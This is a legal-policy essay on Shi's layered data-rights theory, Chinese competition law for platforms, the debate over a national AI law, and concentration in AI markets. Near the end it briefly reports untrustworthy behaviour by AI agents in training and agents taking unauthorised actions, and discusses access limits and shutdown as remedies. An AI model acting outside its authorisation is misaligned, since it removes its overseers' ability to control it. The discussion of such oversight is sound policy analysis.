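A platform that sees every sale in a market knows more about it than any merchant does, which is why the guidelines treat data as a factor in finding dominance. This raises the question of who has rights in that data. Shi took up the question in *数据概念的解构与数据法律制度的构建* ("Deconstructing the Concept of Data and Constructing a Legal System for Data"), a 2023 article in the Peking University Law Journal. He developed his approach further in *数据分层确权的法理构造* ("The Jurisprudential Construction of Layered Data Rights") (Shi, 2025).

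Shi begins by distinguishing three terms that people use interchangeably. Information is the content, data is what carries it, and "digital" describes the technical form in which it travels. A message sent from one phone to another involves all three, but he argues that each needs its own rules. If a shop deletes the file containing a customer's address, the data is gone, but anyone who remembers the address still has the information. Privacy law protects the customer's interest in the content, whereas rules on data as a resource govern what the shop may do with the file.

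The other distinction, which the 2025 article credits to the 2023 one, is between data *about* someone and data that someone *controls or processes*. Chinese policy sorts data into personal, enterprise and public data, and Shi shows that these categories rest on different criteria. Personal data is defined by whom it describes, and enterprise data by who produced or lawfully obtained it. One record can therefore be both, and a rule that gives "enterprise data" to the enterprise would ignore the person the data describes. Shi instead asks whom each record describes and who collects, stores or processes it, and recognises a separate set of interests for each group.

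Shi rejects ownership for either group. Ownership suits things that only one person can use at a time, while many firms can use the same dataset at once. It also needs a stable object, but data is so easy to copy that its origin becomes hard to trace. Finally, an owner should hold the rights of possession, use, income and disposal together, which cannot work if several firms control the same data and each makes something different from it. He also expects ownership to encourage the firms with the most data to hoard it.

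Separating data from information does not by itself lead to this conclusion. Ji Hailong (2018), in *数据的私法定位与保护*, drew much the same line between a data file and its content, but concluded that whoever makes the file should own it. Ji's reasoning is partly about bankruptcy. If a cloud company fails, an owner can normally take back its property, while a customer with only a contract may have to wait with the other creditors. Shi's scheme is less clear about how that customer would be treated.

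He replaces ownership of data with three limited rights: to hold it, to use it and to trade it. A firm can acquire these rights by consent or contract, by law, or through its own work processing the data. They are weakest for raw data, where the interests of the people described come first, and strongest for derived data, which a firm has transformed into something new.

Shi also wants a field of study called data law (数据法学), with the act of processing as its basic concept. He has a good practical reason, which is that Chinese legislation defines processing inconsistently. The Data Security Law lists seven acts of processing, the Personal Information Protection Law adds deletion, and the Cybersecurity Law treats "processing" as one act among several. Suzhou's local rules add destruction. A firm subject to all of them can't be sure that the word means the same thing in each. Song Baozhen and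 Zhao Qiang (2024), in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓*, a survey of Chinese scholarship on digital law, report the criticism that this scholarship produces an academic bubble by neglecting basic legal theory. That criticism doesn't apply to sorting out inconsistent definitions, though ordinary statutory interpretation could also do this.

### A merchant's sales records

Suppose a merchant sells kettles through a platform. Each order record shows the buyer's name and address, the model, the price and the time. The record is about the buyer and also about the merchant, whose prices and sales may be trade secrets. The platform collects and stores it. Shi's scheme then gives roughly these answers:

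| | Who may hold it | Who may use it | Who may sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single order records | The platform and the merchant, neither exclusively | Either, within the purpose of collection or the permission given | Nobody, while they reveal personal details or trade secrets |
| The platform's organised order database | The platform, exclusively | The platform, within the same limits | The platform, to a limited extent, once it has removed those details |
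| A report on regional demand, made from many shops' orders | The platform that made it | The platform, freely, once the data is anonymised | The platform, freely, on the same condition |

The platform needs the records to deliver kettles and handle refunds. Using them to choose which kettle to launch under its own brand goes beyond that purpose, so the platform may not do it unless the merchant has agreed. Li and colleagues note that the European Commission opened an investigation of Amazon in 2019 over this kind of use of sellers' non-public data.

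Leaving out sellers' names is not enough to anonymise the regional report. If a region has only two kettle sellers and the report gives total sales of 1,000, the seller that sold 700 can work out that its rival sold 300. The report then reveals a trade secret and makes it easier for the two to coordinate prices.

Under Shi's rules, the platform's exclusive hold on its database must not stop the merchant from licensing the underlying records to others. But this permission is of little use to a merchant who cannot get a copy of them. If the platform offers no export function, a merchant who moves to a rival starts there without a sales history, which makes leaving harder even without an exclusivity clause.

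### Three sets of rules

The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form. Like Shi, it separates the record from the content. The definition is wider than Shi needs for his argument, because it includes paper ledgers. He bases much of his case against ownership on how easily data can be copied, and a paper ledger is not easy to copy. The law mainly concerns security and does not determine whether the platform or the merchant may sell the kettle records.

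The policy that the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in December 2022 comes closer to an answer. It aims to "activate the potential" of data as a factor of production, as translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET. It divides data rights into the rights to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to trade data products. Shi asks why each right should cover something different. If the right to trade covers only finished products, he sees no legal basis for selling data that has not yet been made into a product. The National Data Administration later defined all three as rights over "data", which answers this objection, but he still finds that its definitions favour processors over the people and businesses the data describes. The 2022 policy also provides for those who are the source of data to obtain it or to copy and transfer it, which would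 help the kettle merchant. But the merchant could not sue on the basis of this provision, because the policy is not a statute.

The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, is enforceable and forbids a business to use improper means, such as fraud, coercion or getting round technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. A rival platform that breaks through access controls to copy the order database would violate this clause. The clause protects something like Shi's right to hold data, but it does so by prohibiting conduct instead of creating a property right. It does not require the platform to give the merchant a copy.

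### Whether new rights are needed

Several civil law scholars want stronger rights than Shi does. Wang Liming (2023), in *数据何以确权*, would respect the prior rights of those the data comes from and give the processor a property right that includes income and disposal. Liu Wenjie (2023), in *数据产权的法律表达*, would give the producer of the data a single comprehensive right centred on control of access. In the kettle example, the merchant who made the sale and the platform that recorded it would then dispute which of them is the producer. Shi avoids this dispute by giving both of them something.

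The main objection to his scheme arises because it gives something to everyone. Zhou Hanhua (2023), in *数据确权的误区*, argues that the law should protect data only through liability, so that whoever causes harm pays for it, and that Chinese law already protects data more strongly than that. In Zhou's view, new rights would add nothing useful and would have to be a bundle divided among many holders, each of whom could block the data's use. This risk grows quickly with the number of holders. If a project needs permission from ten holders and each independently agrees with a probability of 90%, it has about a 35% chance of getting all ten permissions. With twenty holders, the chance falls to 12%.

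Shi accepts that exclusive rights would obstruct the use of data, but says the rights he proposes are mostly not exclusive. He argues that without any rights, buyers stay out of the market because they cannot judge whether a seller obtained data lawfully, and people whose information is misused cannot effectively protect themselves.

The answer is convincing for raw data, which several firms may hold in parallel. It is weaker for organised and derived data, because Shi makes the right to hold those exclusive. A large platform has most of its data in those forms, and the 2025 clause already protects them against theft. His better point is that a ban on improper copying does not assure the buyer of a dataset that no third party will claim it later. He notes that the registration certificates local governments now issue count only as preliminary evidence. A reliable register might solve much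 of that problem without creating three new rights.

*数据产权分置下反垄断规则调适与制度构建* warns that exclusive rights for those who control data could help the largest platforms monopolise it further, and proposes compelling them to open essential data to others. Under the proposal, officials would weigh privacy and the incentive to invest before ordering access. They would also have to decide which data is essential. A rival can build a shop without a kettle seller's order history, but it may need millions of such histories to build a competing recommendation system.

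## AI legislation and competition in AI markets

On 24 December 2025 Shi published an article in Legal Daily, the Communist Party's legal newspaper, calling for legislation to promote the healthy development of artificial intelligence. China has no comprehensive AI law and regulates AI through general statutes and ministry rules on particular uses. According to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025), Shi's article revived debate over how Beijing should regulate AI.

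### What Shi has called for

MLex's summary gives Shi's conclusion but not his reasons. It also omits whether he wants one comprehensive law or several statutes, what the legislation should cover and who should enforce it. The phrase "healthy development" is weak evidence of how he weighs development against safety, because the State Council and the legislature use it in their own plans. It makes development the aim without defining which limits count as healthy.

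His commentary on Alibaba, which favoured an observation period for new industries, better reflects his instincts. He might be less patient with AI, because a faulty medical model can cause harm that a later fine cannot undo.

Data is the only part of an AI law on which Shi has published a detailed position. Under his layered rights, a platform could train a model on its customers' order records only if this fell within the purpose for which it collected them, or if it had permission. It could use properly anonymised derived data freely. A developer that copies public web pages has no such purpose or permission, so it would have to argue that its work in processing the pages gave it a right to use them.

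MLex's summary names no specific AI risk and does not mention loss of human control of AI. Other Chinese lawyers do discuss control. In *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*, Chen Bin (2026) reports a speech by Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, who said AI is increasingly a system that acts in the world. Li called for rules on the identity of AI agents, what they may do, what records they keep and how people control them, and for faster work on a "basic law" on AI.

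In October 2026, Shi chaired the opening of an international symposium on data and AI law at his university, where he heads the data law institute. Legal Daily reported that the symposium's topics included liability for AI products and the ethical risks of humanlike agents, but did not report his views on either.

### The argument for a comprehensive law

Scholars have written two model statutes. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced the first in August 2023, and DigiChina (2023) published it in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0*. The second, from 2024, is *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues. At the time, Zhang worked at the institute that Shi now heads, but this does not make the draft evidence of Shi's views.

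Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* compares the two drafts. The Academy's version would create a dedicated AI regulator, license high-risk activities and set separate duties for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. The later draft relies on risk-based regulation, with closer oversight of advanced systems and fuller rules on liability. It would also let developers train on copyrighted works in most cases.

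Liability provides the best argument for a national statute. Suppose one company develops a general model, another adapts it to read medical scans, and a hospital relies on it and misses a tumour. The Civil Code's rules on product and medical liability apply, but they give a court little guidance on how to divide the loss among the three. A ministry cannot fill this gap by itself, because China's Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law for statutes and bars ministries from creating new duties without a basis in higher law.

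Wang Yi argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that China's scattered AI provisions leave some conduct unregulated and regulate other conduct twice because they have no common purpose. Wang would make trustworthiness that purpose. Yu Fei, a vice president of Shi's university, argued at a seminar that dispersed rules, inconsistent standards and unclear responsibility raise companies' costs, while a systematic law would let them plan (Beijing News, *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展*, 2026).

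In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》* (2024), Zhang Linghan proposes a short but comprehensive statute in the form of "general provisions". Its goal would be to promote development, and the detailed system would follow in stages. In *人工智能立法* (2024), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei similarly propose combining general rules with specific ones. They want the law to set clear safety limits so that officials cannot use a vague idea of safety to hold back industry.

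### The argument for waiting

By 2024 most scholars favoured faster AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules, according to the editors' introduction to *人工智能法:必要性与可行性*, a forum by Yang Jianjun and colleagues (2024). Mei Xiaying argued in 2025 that it was too early to legislate.

The main reason to wait is that AI may soon outgrow the categories a statute fixes. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with duties that depended mainly on how people use a system. ChatGPT appeared the next year, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models before they passed the act in 2024. If they had passed it two years earlier, they would have had to amend it almost immediately. But the example also weakens the case for waiting, because the EU was able to add the rules, and AI will probably keep changing however long a legislature waits.

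*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, objects to laws built around lists of risks. Such lists group discrimination, job losses and the fear that AI will dominate people, though these arise at different stages and from different abilities. The essay traces many of the risks to a mismatch between what a system can do and how well it judges. By this reasoning, a model with poor judgment that only drafts emails needs less regulation than one with equally poor judgment that can make payments. This is a good way to rank risks, but a comprehensive law could use it too.

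Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, prefers separate rules first and a unified law later. In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi argued that uses of AI differ so much between industries that a law covering all of them could end up containing only empty principles. Narrow rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and synthetic media have dealt with problems as they arose. Court cases and local experiments can then supply material for a national law. Zhi would start on that law once legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how existing regulation works.

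None of these conditions has a clear threshold, so officials could always say that the conditions had not yet been met. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years also give some support to the case for a single law. They include settling who may use and profit from data, dividing liability among developers, providers and users, and moving rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry regulations into higher-ranking law. Separate statutes could do all this, but they would have to use the same definitions, which is much of what supporters want from a single law.

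In the same interview Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, suggested that legislators concentrate on a framework that sets out the values every AI company must consider and divides decisions among public bodies. This is close to Zhang's "general provisions" and seems the most workable compromise. A short statute could settle liability and official powers now and leave technical thresholds to regulations, which are easier to change. Its liability rules would still have to be specific enough to help the patient in the earlier example, or Zhi's warning about empty principles would prove right.

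### Where the law stands

Xu and Zhang note that the State Council's 2023 legislative plan listed a draft AI law, but the legislature's plan for that year did not. Both bodies published their 2026 plans on 11 May. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI, along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms and other common elements. The legislature was more cautious. It asked the bodies concerned to research and draft AI legislation promptly, but scheduled deliberation only "as circumstances permit".

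On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that the commission would speed up the legislative process for the AI law. TMTPost's *将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reports that Jiang wanted AI to run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. IT Home's report of the same briefing (2026) adds that Jiang promised systems for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that people must direct AI's development. At a Beijing conference that autumn, Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice again called for progress on AI legislation, Beijing News reported on 2 November. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reports that Wang Hongyu, a senior legislative official, also hinted at the government's approach.

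Legal 500's guide notes that the government has not published an official draft. A bill normally goes through three readings in the Standing Committee, so a law is unlikely until well into 2027.

Local legislatures have moved faster. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted the first AI regulations in 2022, mainly to develop the industry. Outlook Weekly's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes a second round of local legislation this year. Drafts are at first review in Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen. Guangzhou is preparing for a third review, and Hangzhou and Guangdong province have consulted the public. All these drafts are still presented as measures to promote AI, but they regulate it in more detail than the 2022 regulations did.

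They generally keep the approach that Shenzhen and Shanghai introduced. High-risk uses need a prior assessment and a system of risk warnings, while for other uses providers disclose information first and officials control problems afterwards. Nanjing and Hangzhou would let companies test technologies of uncertain risk within set limits. Jiangsu's draft would require providers to explain, on request, algorithmic decisions that may affect a person's rights in healthcare, finance, justice or public administration. Hangzhou's draft also targets employers who use AI as a pretext for dismissing staff.

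Outlook Weekly links the explanation duties to keeping AI under human control, and says that recently disclosed cases of untrustworthy behaviour by agents in training have made this more urgent. An explanation helps a patient or borrower challenge a decision, but it does much less to stop an agent that takes an unauthorised action in seconds. Stopping such an agent requires limits on its access and a working way to shut it down.

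The experts and local officials the magazine interviewed want national law to settle liability, citizens' rights and regulation across regions. They want the law first to state that AI has no legal personality and that people bear responsibility for it, then to divide that responsibility among those who provide, deploy and use a system. A city cannot do this well on its own, because the developer, the cloud company and the injured person may be in different provinces.

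### How an AI market becomes concentrated

A law on liability and safety would not by itself keep AI markets competitive. It could favour large companies, which can spread the cost of assessments over more customers.

The cost of training a model has a similar effect. Suppose customers spend 3 billion yuan a year on AI services and each developer must spend 1 billion a year on training to stay competitive. Even if serving customers cost nothing and developers shared the sales equally, only three could cover their costs. If training cost 200 million yuan a year, fifteen could. Chen Bing and Dong Siyan (2025), in *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, credit the Chinese developer DeepSeek with greatly reducing the cost of training and running models. Such savings allow more developers to compete only if the leading ones do not spend them on training larger models.

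Chen and Dong of Nankai University examine the industry layer by layer, starting with computing power. They put Nvidia's share of the world market for AI chips at nearly 90%, and note that new developers usually rent computing power from cloud companies. A cloud company that also sells its own model has a reason to give rival developers worse terms. If it is dominant, the Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits it from unjustified refusals to deal and from discrimination.

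China's rules on abuse also cover a dominant firm that refuses reasonable access to an essential facility, something rivals cannot do without. Yin Jiguo (2025), in *论人工智能时代反垄断法必需设施理论的适用*, would ask whether the rival has a workable alternative and whether legal or economic obstacles prevent it from building one. Rented computing power will often not count as an essential facility under this test as long as several cloud companies sell it. When American export controls cause the shortage of chips, no firm can be ordered under Chinese competition law to supply them.

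Competition law can be easier to apply to data that has only one source. Chen and Dong describe China's first antitrust case on financial data, which Shanghai's market regulator decided in 2024. Ningbo Senpu held the exclusive right to sell real-time data on a money broker's bond trades. It set a minimum purchase of 700,000 yuan, which forced customers to buy more than they needed. The ordinary rules on abuse of dominance were enough to deal with this. Those rules fit the text used to train a general model less well, because it comes from a vast number of sources and a rival can usually replace any one of them. A hospital group's scans or a platform's sales records are more plausible candidates for compulsory access.

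A company that controls a leading model can squeeze the businesses that build on it. For example, it might charge other developers 80 yuan per customer for access to the model while selling its own finished service for 90. A developer with other costs of 15 yuan per customer would lose 5 yuan on each sale if it matched that price, even if it were as efficient as the company. The statute does not list this kind of squeeze separately, so the authority would have to treat it as an unfairly high price or as discrimination, or use its power to recognise other abuses. Chen and Dong also warn of companies that release a model openly to attract developers, then close it once those developers depend on it.

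Finally, a company that controls an older product can use it to distribute and sell AI. A phone maker may preinstall its own assistant, or an office software company may require customers to take its model with its word processor. The bans on tying and forced exclusivity cover such conduct by dominant firms, and officials gained experience in proving it from the Alibaba case. Chen and Dong consider applications the most competitive layer and the least prone to monopoly. That is plausible for small developers' apps, but less so for the operating systems and app stores that distribute them.

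### What competition law misses

Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, are concerned that firms will extend power from one concentrated layer of the supply chain to the others. Chinese law has difficulty addressing this because authorities usually look for dominance in one market at a time. A company with 35% of cloud computing, 30% of model sales and 45% of office software would fall below the one-half share at which the law presumes dominance in each market, yet customers may find it hard to avoid. Chen and Dong would therefore give less weight to shares of a single market and more to whether rivals can do without what the company controls.

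They also find a gap in merger control. Firms must report a merger only if at least two of them each have more than 800 million yuan in annual Chinese sales, and a developer that gives its model away may have almost none. The gap is narrower than they suggest, because State Council rules from 2008 already let the authority examine deals below the notification thresholds, and the 2022 amendment wrote that power into the statute. The authority still has to notice such deals, which is harder when a company hires a rival's staff instead of buying the firm. After Microsoft hired the core team of the developer Inflection AI in 2024, Britain's competition authority treated the arrangement as a merger but cleared it.

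Chen and Dong want merger reviews to consider control of data and computing power, and would let merging firms defend a deal by promising to open their core algorithms or interfaces. They also warn that developers may open a model and later close it, so the authority would need to make such promises binding for long enough to be effective. They propose market studies modelled on British practice and some openness requirements for the owner of a dominant general-purpose model. But they oppose forcing every developer to publish its model, because this would remove much of the reward for building one.

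Wang Lei (2026), in *生成式人工智能垄断风险及其合作监管*, proposes that large technology companies regulate themselves at each layer, in cooperation with the antitrust authority. These companies know their systems better than officials do. But Wang traces the risk of monopoly to their control of data and computing power, so self-regulation would need strong outside checks. MLex's *China urged to fast-track AI antitrust guidelines as competition risks mount* (2026) reports that Wu Zhenguo, the former antitrust chief, wants the authority to write guidelines for AI. Wu's concerns include control of data, lock-in by algorithms and closed ecosystems. Guidelines could come sooner than an AI law, though they could not change the statute.

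The prediction that a few firms will dominate is open to dispute. Truth on the Market's *The Missing Rival* objects that the usual account lists American companies and leaves out their Chinese competitors. Chinese open models make it harder for any developer to overcharge, but they help less if they run on the same scarce chips or reach users through the same few app stores.

MLex's summary of Shi's article does not mention concentration in AI markets, but two of his older arguments are relevant. His 2022 warning about industries that fall under the control of the same investors would apply to technology groups that buy stakes in several model developers. However, his argument for an observation period for new industries would favour leaving those developers alone for now. Both arguments predate ChatGPT, and the choice between them depends on how quickly control of computing power and distribution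 becomes hard to reverse.

His work on administrative monopoly applies more directly, because local governments also shape this market. Chen and Dong report that China had 87 monitored AI computing centres by the end of July 2024, which used only about 30% of their capacity on average. Huang Yong, a competition scholar who also advised on the Anti-Monopoly Law, warned at the seminar where Yu spoke that surplus computing power could become a new form of self-defeating competition. The idle centres suggest that subsidies have put capacity in the wrong places, though the most advanced chips may still be scarce.

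If a city subsidises AI companies only when they rent from its own centre, it splits the national market and protects a supplier that may be worse. Fair competition review should catch this before the subsidy takes effect. At the October 2026 symposium, the laboratory that Shi directs released an international version of an AI system for such reviews.
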